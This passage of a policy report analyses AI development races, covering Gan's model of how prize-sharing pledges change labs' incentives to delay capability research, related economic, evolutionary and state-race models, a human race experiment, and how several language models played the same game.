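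Delay gives safety research more time to catch up before stronger models arrive, but it also means more months of running models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so an extra month reduces the total danger. He calls this reduction the value of a month, V, and measures it in *cumulative hazard*, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so a probability of 75 per cent means a hazard of 1.39. If V is 8.3 per cent, one more month lowers that hazard by 0.083 and the probability to about 73 per cent.

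Suppose there are N labs and each accounts for an equal part of the hazard. A lab that arrives a month later on its own removes only V/N. In return it bears two costs. It waits longer for its gains, which costs r, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win, which costs κ(N − 1)w/N. Here κ measures how much the odds depend on arriving early, and w is the part of the industry's final value that depends on who wins. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by N gives Gan's condition:

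V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear. For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and w at 0.5. With that κ, a lab one year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 per cent, and tripling that gives a hurdle of 8.25 per cent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

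Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of the hurdle. Another 0.5 points, (N − 1)r, come from the *hazard externality*, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab doesn't count. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest.

Gan compares a common rule with racing. The rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. If all the labs slow down together, none loses ground to another, and the group counts all of the hazard it removes. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25 per cent. In the baseline, a month is worth more when labs develop faster, so labs with a higher hurdle settle at a faster pace.

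### Half the prize, and all of it

| What happens to the prize | w | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps all of it | 0.5 | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half goes to outsiders | 0.33 | 5.75% | about 15% | about 25 months | about 59% |
| The three labs split half equally | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
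| The three labs split all of it equally | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | no effect | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares and risks come from Gan, except for the row for outsiders, which was calculated from his formulas. He got the figures for w = 0.25 by making the prize smaller. They also apply to sharing, because the labs' choices depend only on how the prize compares with what they would have anyway.

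To see where the values of w come from, suppose each of three labs will have 1 whoever wins, and the prize is worth 3. The total is 6, and half of it depends on who wins. If the labs split half the prize equally, each is sure of 1.5 and they compete for the other 1.5, which is a quarter of the total. If that half goes instead to outsiders whom the labs care nothing about, each lab is sure of only 1 and they still compete for 1.5, which is now a third of a total of 4.5.

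Pledging a fraction τ lowers w to w(1 − τ) if it is split equally among the labs, and to w(1 − τ)/(1 − τw) if it is given to outsiders. Even a gift that the labs consider worthless helps here, because a catastrophe would also destroy each lab's secure stake. Such a gift helped the teams with an existing business at stake for the same reason.

A donation works much better if the labs value the cause. Every lab can take satisfaction in the same donation, whereas a payment benefits only the lab that receives it. At a donation enmity of 0.4, giving away half the prize would lower w to 0.21, slightly below the 0.25 from an equal split. The two match when a lab values a donated dollar a third as much as a dollar of its own. But an equal split returns a third of the shared money to the winner. If the winner instead paid half the prize to its two rivals, w would fall to 0.125 and the risk to about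 32 per cent.

Sharing a small part of the prize again achieves little. Splitting a tenth of it equally lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 per cent. Splitting half lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, and splitting the other half lowers it by 37 more, to about 12 per cent.

Even when the labs share the whole prize, the risk is twice what it would be under a common rule. Each lab still counts only a third of the danger from its own speed, so it accepts a month of delay only if that reduces the hazard by three times as much as the group would require. Under the common rule, the labs together still accept a 6 per cent risk because they discount later gains and, like the firms in the earlier example, leave out losses to everyone else.

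The 12 per cent figure depends heavily on how patient the labs are. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, which an investor in a risky company might well demand, original calculations for this report put the risk at about 30 per cent for three labs that shared everything, and about 13 per cent under a common rule. The model also leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period. Labs that expected better models to bring in more money would have another reason to hurry, which sharing the final prize might not remove. Spending 0.33 per cent of compute on capability research would mean nearly stopping it, and a pledge about money seems unlikely to persuade any existing lab to do that.

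### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The contest accounts for so much of the hurdle mostly because of that target. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent, and he assigns the rest to the contest because the model has no other force.

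The target also determines only the product of κ and w, so w could be 0.25 if κ were twice as large. An equal split halves the product in either case, so its effect hardly changes, but a gift to outsiders works less well when the prize is a larger part of the labs' total. If w were 0.75 and κ correspondingly smaller, giving half the prize away would lower the hurdle only to 6.75 per cent.

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads the labs to choose the 50 per cent target, because a month of delay adds too much exposure to dangerous models. The paper also assumes that the labs pick one research share and keep it, so they can't react when a rival pulls ahead. It is a single-author preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. He says he checked all the output, but the results still need independent replication.

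### How much of the danger the contest explains

Removing the contest closes 63 points of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent. This is the most favourable figure for sharing, because it applies to a case where nobody has yet dealt with the hazard externality.

Suppose another measure had already made each lab count all the danger that its own research adds. A lab would then accept a month of delay once V reached r + κ(N − 1)w/N, which is 2.75 per cent. The labs would spend 3.1 per cent of their compute on capability research, and the risk would be 33 per cent. Sharing the whole prize would then lower the risk by only 27 more percentage points, or 39 per cent of the gap. Gan's average over the two orders in which the measures can be applied is 65 per cent.

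The order of the measures matters because the two forces multiply each other. Compared with a lab that counts all of the danger, one that counts a third of it gives every private gain from speed, including its gain in the contest, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Either measure alone therefore reduces the danger a great deal, and whichever comes second reduces it by less.

Gan repeats the exercise assuming that full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk. The third row below follows from his figures.

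| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Capability research without the contest | 0.33% of compute | 5.2% of compute |
| Risk if the labs share the whole prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap the contest explains, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| If removed second | 39% | 20% |
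| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The risk left after full sharing is almost the same in both columns, although one race starts out three times as dangerous. A month of delay removes less danger in the safer world, so even with no prize to compete for, labs there develop much faster than labs in the more dangerous world. Sharing lowers the risk by about 15 points in the safer world, compared with 63 in the more dangerous one.

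The contest accounts for less of the gap as the starting risk falls further. If it is removed first, its share is 58 per cent at a starting risk of 20 per cent and 35 per cent at 15 per cent. Below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past the 50 per cent target on their own, so sharing has nothing to correct. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of the risk of catastrophe between 5 and 10 per cent. He argues that the figure for his model should be higher because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens. That is reasonable, but if this model is right, someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff would carry a risk of 10 per cent should expect little from a pledge.

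### Sharing findings instead of money

In the model, labs can remove both the contest and the hazard externality by publishing every capability finding immediately. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. No lab can then get ahead. Each lab's research moves a frontier they all share, so each weighs the whole danger against its own discounting. Average research falls to 0.06 per cent of compute, the same as under the common rule.

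Gan's result requires labs to disclose their most valuable secrets completely and immediately, and real publication would fall well short of that. A lab that released its findings late would keep a head start, and research it kept private would give it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use the published findings. Armstrong and colleagues suggested shared discoveries as a way to lower enmity between teams. Gan's result is stronger, but labs would probably find it easier to promise money than to disclose their secrets.

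### More labs, more danger

If the prize and each lab's secure stake stay the same, the hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Capability research's share of compute rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent, where 95 is the most the model allows, and the risk rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. Each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each of them counts as its own.

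Sharing deals only with the first of these effects. When the labs share the whole prize, the hurdle is still Nr, which is 0.5 per cent for two labs and 1.25 per cent for five. In Gan's check with five labs, removing the contest first closes 83 per cent of the gap instead of 91.

These results assume that each new lab brings its own compute without changing the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, and research can fall as more labs join. In all the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

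Similarly, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. It also finds that once there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Tan found the same behaviour among developers about to deploy. Dziuda gives much the same reason for it as Tan in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school: a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

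More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of those resources on the danger reverses at the critical number of competitors. When there are few competitors, more resources can make the technology safer, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Mergers would also reduce the number of parties to a sharing pledge, though they would somewhat weaken ordinary competition.

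### When one lab slows down alone

One lab limiting its own capability research reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A joint promise to slow down would not last in the model unless it were enforced, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

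UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the other model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to moving carefully leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win. Their odds also depend more on their own speed, which encourages them to hurry. But they now expect to end up with more, so a further gain in the contest matters less relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times each lab's secure stake and speed up if it is less. At exactly three times, which is Gan's baseline, the two effects cancel.

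Sharing makes the prize smaller in this sense. Splitting half of it equally lowers the ratio from 3 to 1, so if one lab slowed down a little, its rivals would speed up slightly. The industry would still be far slower than without the pledge, but a lab that hoped to set an example by slowing a little further would have less influence on the others.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on oversight rather than on sharing or a common rule. Its six signatories promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which President Trump called "self-policing". The Accord does not appoint a common auditor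 or specify a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and they aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI or changes what the winner keeps.

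Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in his model, since every term in the hurdle stays the same. It could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety work. Gan can't use the model to predict whether audits would have that effect, because he fixes the amount of safety research instead of letting labs choose it. So he sets a higher amount for every lab and recalculates the race.

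If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further, but the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, the most the rule would allow. Labs would also speed up if safety research became more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would lower the risk to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace, but the faster pace would bring it back up to 66. Fudenberg and Koh find that when two firms can change pace at any time, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

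Gan's figures also suggest that if the labs pledged to share the whole prize and 25 per cent of compute went to safety, they would spend 2.7 per cent on capability research and face a risk of about 8 per cent. That is lower than the 12 per cent from sharing everything at the present level of safety work, but about twice the 4 per cent that a common rule would achieve with the extra safety research.

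## When could sharing fail to reduce risk, or increase it?

In the 2013 race model, and in the version by Bova and colleagues, precautions slow a team down but cost it no money. Real safety work requires salaries and computing power, and a team that would keep less of the prize if it won has less reason to pay for them.

### When safety costs money

Take a single team with no rivals. Let W be the value to it of a safe win, and suppose that a safety level of s costs cs²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The team maximises

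Ws − cs²/2,

and therefore chooses s = W/c, with a maximum of 1. If W is 80 and c is 100, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it has promised half the prize to a cause it doesn't value, W falls to 40 and it chooses 0.4. The pledge has raised the risk of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent. (This illustration is original, as are the other calculations in this section unless a source is named.)

In a race, this effect competes with the one that makes sharing useful. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, the winner pays the loser a share σ, and each team spends ks²/2 on its own precautions whether or not it wins. With the prize set at 1, each team chooses

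s = μ(1 − σ)/[2(1 − 2σ + kμ)].

The table gives the risk of disaster for a capability range, μ, of 0.5. Full safety costs a team k/2.

| Loser's share | Safety costs no money | Full safety costs 10% of the prize | Half the prize | One and a half times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 77% | 83% | 90% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 69% | 81% | 91% |
| 40% | 25% | 50% | 79% | 91% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 92% |

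Paying the loser reduces risk as long as kμ is below 1, which in this race means that full safety costs less than the whole prize. The limit is lower for donations to a cause that the teams don't much like. At a donation enmity of 0.8, a pledge increases risk once full safety costs more than a quarter of the prize. If the teams consider the cause worthless, a pledge increases risk whenever safety costs anything.

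The best reply is that the prize may be enormous. The Windfall Clause would apply only to extremely large profits, and a safety budget would probably be small by comparison. If W were 300 in the single-team example, the team could give away half of it and still choose full safety.

That reply is weaker for a firm that doubts it will see a windfall, because the firm pays for safety work whether or not the windfall comes. If it thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 300, it behaves as though W were 30, and pledging half the prize lowers its safety level from 0.3 to 0.15. A pledge that also funded safety work during the race would avoid this.

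### When a loser's share attracts more teams

A promise to pay losers may draw more teams into the race. In the 2013 model with no information, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If a pledge halves enmity but also doubles the number of teams, the risk stays the same.

Risk can rise when more teams join, because each loser's share of the prize shrinks. With two teams and a capability range of 0.5, a promise by the winner to give the loser a third of the prize lowers the risk from 75 to 50 per cent. If another team joins and the two losers split that third, the risk rises to 78 per cent, slightly higher than with two teams and no promise. If two more teams join instead of one, it rises to 85 per cent.

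Whether teams would join depends on what they know about their own ability. A team that doesn't know how able it is expects an average share of the prize with or without the pledge, so the pledge attracts it only by making the race safer. A team that knows it is weak is a bigger problem, because it would stay out of a winner-takes-all race but might enter if losing earned it a sixth of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues can't say how strong this effect would be, since their model takes the number of competitors as given. They note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme, and suggest that a model in which states choose whether to enter would help explain why.

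Donating the money to good causes largely avoids the problem, since a team doesn't have to enter the race to enjoy the donation. Another solution is to settle the list of recipients in advance. Rivals could also pay a weak team to stay out of the race instead of paying it for losing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states disclose their nuclear capabilities and receive help with peaceful technology.

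### Fears that money does not reduce

A state may race because it fears what the winner will do to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to treat a race for a powerful military technology as bargaining over "shares of a pie", because the winner's power could grow greatly and suddenly. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. People who want their country to race usually assume that AGI would provide such a lead and that an authoritarian rival might use it to dominate the world permanently. A share of the winner's gains wouldn't address that fear. The losing state would need a credible guarantee about how the winner will use its power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum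 think a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI is most plausible when the rival can't credibly promise not to dominate others with it.

This kind of enmity would also decrease if states believed that the winner's lead would be limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to develop AGI would necessarily be able to dominate the rest, and they write that losing is much less frightening without that prospect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that specialists disagree about this. Some fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even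 unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Incompatible values may also prevent sharing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Someone who believes this may object to paying the loser at all, because the money would strengthen a government they consider dangerous.

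The effect on the race can be calculated. Suppose that each team's payoff falls by h for every unit its rival gains. With a loser's share of σ, enmity becomes

(1 + h)(1 − 2σ)/[1 − σ(1 + h)].

If h is 0.5, enmity starts at 1.5, so each team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. The loser would have to receive a third of the prize to bring enmity down to 1, the starting level for purely selfish teams. If h is 1, each team cares only about the difference between its own gains and its rival's, and enmity stays at 2 for any share short of an even split. If h is above 1, a small share increases enmity.

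Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) does the same, giving the example of two leaders who would each rather see the other's country dominate the world than have both destroyed in a nuclear war. This assumption seems right for a disaster on that scale, but less certain for one that both countries would survive. Rivals with incompatible values would probably get more from an agreement on what any winner may do with its AI than from one about money.

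A lab may also believe that only it would build AI safely, the belief behind Tan's saviour premium. In the 2013 model, suppose each team thinks its rival's system is half as likely to be safe as its own would be with the same precautions. Even if the winner splits the prize evenly, each team values a rival's win half as much as its own, so the effective enmity is 0.5 instead of 0. With a capability range of 0.5 and no information, this leaves a 50 per cent risk of disaster. An even split removes the risk only if each team thinks its rival's system is at least three quarters as likely to be safe as its own.

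These teams need evidence of each other's carefulness more than they need money. Tests by outsiders whom both trust might provide that evidence if the results were good. If the tests confirmed that one team was more careless, its rival would have a better reason to race than before.

### When losing already matters little

Someone who expects to die in a disaster may not care much who wins. In the model, two teams with an enmity of only 0.1, no information and a capability range of 0.5 would choose full safety without any pledge to share gains. If real teams like these cut corners anyway, the model must be missing something.

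One possibility is that they underestimate the danger. Suppose teams see only a fraction f of the true risk, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster looks like 10 per cent when f is a third. They then credit extra precautions with only a third of their real benefit, and the actual risk becomes

1/f − μ/(en),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The two teams with an enmity of 0.1 remain fully safe as long as they see at least 40 per cent of the danger. If they see a third of it, the risk jumps to 50 per cent.

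A modest pledge can still help here. If the winner donates a quarter of the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.083 and the risk disappears. Both teams would also gain by signing, even on their mistaken view of the danger, because they expect a payoff of 0.86 with the pledge and 0.79 without it. The pledge works because teams that hardly care who wins need little persuasion to stop cutting corners on safety.

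A pledge stops helping when teams underestimate the risk more severely. If they see only a tenth of the danger, they take no precautions, and it would take a donation of 83 per cent to make them fully safe. They would refuse to sign, since they would expect 0.66 with that pledge and 0.86 without it. They need better information about the risk, which a pledge can't provide.

Racers may also misjudge each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which both are better off if neither races, but each has to trust the other to hold back. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't yet appear intent on such a race, even though many Americans believe one is under way.

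Sharing might still help in a trust dilemma by reducing how much a country loses when its trust is misplaced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to illustrate the view they oppose. In it, each of two countries gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the dangers of racing reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, neither country would want to race against a rival it trusted to hold back. But each would hold back only if it thought there was more than an 80 per cent chance that its rival would do the same. If a lone racer had to give 0.5 to the other country, that threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

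Risk-taking can also continue after the race is effectively over. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of losing to Germany can't have been the reason for those risks, so a promise to share the gains would presumably have made little difference. Possible explanations include momentum, ambition and other wartime aims, but we can't tell from a single case which mattered most.

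### Evolutionary models of the race

Most of the case for sharing rests on models in which each team works out its best choice. In evolutionary models, developers instead tend to copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. A safe developer loses a small part of its payoff each round. An unsafe one avoids this loss and works v times as fast (s in the paper), but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and a third kind starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

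The first developer to finish takes the whole prize, and developers that finish together split it. When the race is short and the prize is large compared with the income along the way, developers as a group do better with everyone safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (v = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between them, unsafe behaviour takes over even though the group would do better if everyone were safe.

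Han and colleagues don't study payments to the loser, but their payoffs make it possible to add one. The upper boundary becomes

1 − 1/[(3 − 4σ)v],

while the lower one stays where it is, because developers that behave alike finish together and have nothing to transfer. With v at 1.5, a loser's share of 10 per cent lowers the upper boundary from 0.78 to 0.74, a share of 25 per cent lowers it to 0.67, and an even split lowers it to 0.33, which closes the gap completely. Sharing therefore reduces risk in this model too, and again most of the benefit comes from large shares.

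Making the prize smaller for everyone has almost no effect. In one of their examples, the prize is worth 100 per round, p is 0.6 and unsafe developers have a 10 per cent chance of being caught in each round. If developers placed no value on what they donated, they would have to give away about 99.5 per cent of the prize before always being safe spread more readily than always being unsafe, because only then would the income earned during the race, and the chance of losing it, matter more than winning.

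In a very long race, that income already matters more than the final prize, so sharing the prize would change little. Han and colleagues also find that developers in such races can be more cautious than is good for them as a group when the risk of a setback is fairly low. But their measure of the group's welfare counts only what developers earn, so it can favour risks the public would reject.

Adding developers to a short race widens the range of risk levels at which unsafe behaviour takes over, because the chance that at least one of them will cut corners and win rises. This supports the worry about new developers entering the race. The results for short races also hold when a setback harms all the racers instead of only the one that caused it.

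Later work has kept the rule that a lone winner takes the whole prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same two boundaries. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the company that is ahead at the end wins 100 and the one behind gets none of it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses the same family of models to study another remedy, in which developers promise in advance to behave safely and face sanctions if they break their word. This remedy acts directly on unsafe behaviour and does not change the prize.

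In the evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the most successful strategy at an intermediate level of private risk is to start unsafe and then respond to what the rival does. At the highest level of private risk, starting safe does better. A pledge that made an early lead less valuable might encourage more developers to start safe, though the model doesn't include such a pledge.

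### Races between states

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes states safer, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. So in their model, sharing can't increase risk if all it does is lower enmity, but it may not reduce risk by much. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, or when the loser's precautions matter almost as much as the winner's, the danger is already close to its maximum at low enmity, so lowering enmity from high to moderate barely reduces risk.

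In a race that the higher score always wins, with a capability range of 0.5 and an initial enmity of 1, their formula for states with no information gives a risk of 25 per cent when the loser receives 40 per cent of the prize and only the winner's precautions count. The risk is 37.5 per cent if both states' precautions count equally. The share that removes the risk altogether hardly changes, rising from about 43 to 44 per cent.

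Stafford and colleagues model a race in which two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is safe. A race can have several equilibria, so they focus on the least dangerous one, and they find that this minimum risk never falls as enmity rises.

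Sharing should therefore help in this model too, if the stakes can be divided. In one example, the risk disappears if enmity is low enough for both states to wait until they fully understand the technology. If each deployment of a basic version has a 12.5 per cent chance of ending the race, in victory or disaster, and the example's other values stay the same, enmity has to be 0.16 or less for both to wait. That would require a loser's share of about 46 per cent.

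By lowering enmity, a pledge to share gains could make small improvements in safety less useful, or even harmful. Stafford and colleagues show that making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger, because states that would have waited now deploy it. The improvement helps only if it is large enough to outweigh the extra deployment. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both can hold back while one is ahead. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore remove this restraint. Such a reversal is more likely when enmity is low, since bitter rivals would deploy the riskiest version anyway.

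Giving a laggard technology during the race could reduce the danger between bitter rivals but increase it between milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile race doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, whereas a capable laggard in a bitter race uses it while behind and becomes more careful after catching up. In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous. The results differ because a state that catches up in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has learned how to deploy the same capability more safely. Sharing money only after the race avoids the danger of helping a laggard catch up, because it doesn't affect who is ahead.

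## What do experiments and real contests show?

The models predict that teams will take less risk when losing is less bad for them. People may not always do this, since they can imitate their rivals, misjudge probabilities or enjoy winning for its own sake. A direct test would be to run the same race several times with different payments to the loser. In the closest experiment, people play a race between two companies, but the danger varies rather than the prize.

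### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it equally.

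Players also earned a small number of points in each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

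| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the rules. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so that version is hardly a dilemma. At 90 per cent, two reckless players both lose nearly everything, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

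Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They found practically no difference. Players were less careful at 10 per cent, by about a third of a standard deviation, but this comparison is shaky because the researchers added the 10 per cent version after the first results had surprised them, and because 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two versions. When they allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk no longer had a statistically significant effect. Attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand by asking each player to pick one of six gambles on a coin flip, didn't predict behaviour in the race either.

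The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice much better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because both players were also reacting to earlier events in the race.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind chose it more often. But this estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, that leaders were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe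 again, possibly because habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead. Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

### What the race implies for a promised share

In all three versions the loser got none of the prize, so the experiment does not test sharing. Its results can only suggest how players might respond to a pledge. If players copy their rivals, a pledge that persuaded some teams to be careful might lead others to be careful too, making its total effect larger than in the models. Copying could also undo a pledge, because the other teams might follow one that kept cutting corners.

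The weak response to danger is less encouraging. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cut what two reckless players could expect from 27 points to 7, but people behaved almost the same. If they respond so little to a change that large, they may not respond much to a modest payment for losing.

A test of sharing would probably have to offer the loser a large payment. Under the existing rules, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. If the winner had to give the loser 20 of the 100 points, the player could still expect about 81. Staying Safe would earn as much only if the loser received about 45 points, or 47 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent. (These are original calculations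 that assume the rival doesn't retaliate.) An experiment that paid the loser 10 or 20 points could easily find no effect even if the theory were right.

A setback in the experiment harms only the winner, unlike a disaster in the AI race models. The loser keeps its small earnings from the rounds however reckless either player has been. This difference matters little when the loser expects no share of the gains, but a disaster could take away a promised share. A good test of sharing would therefore pay the loser its share only if the winner avoided a setback.

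### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study by a team that included Domingos and Han, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54 per cent, while its GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 17 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also chose it less often than people did, at 22 and 33 per cent. Google's three Gemini models chose it more often, between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

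Each model's play also varied much less than people's. A program grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three, and nearly all of those from the two Claude models fell into two. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 responded to danger far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

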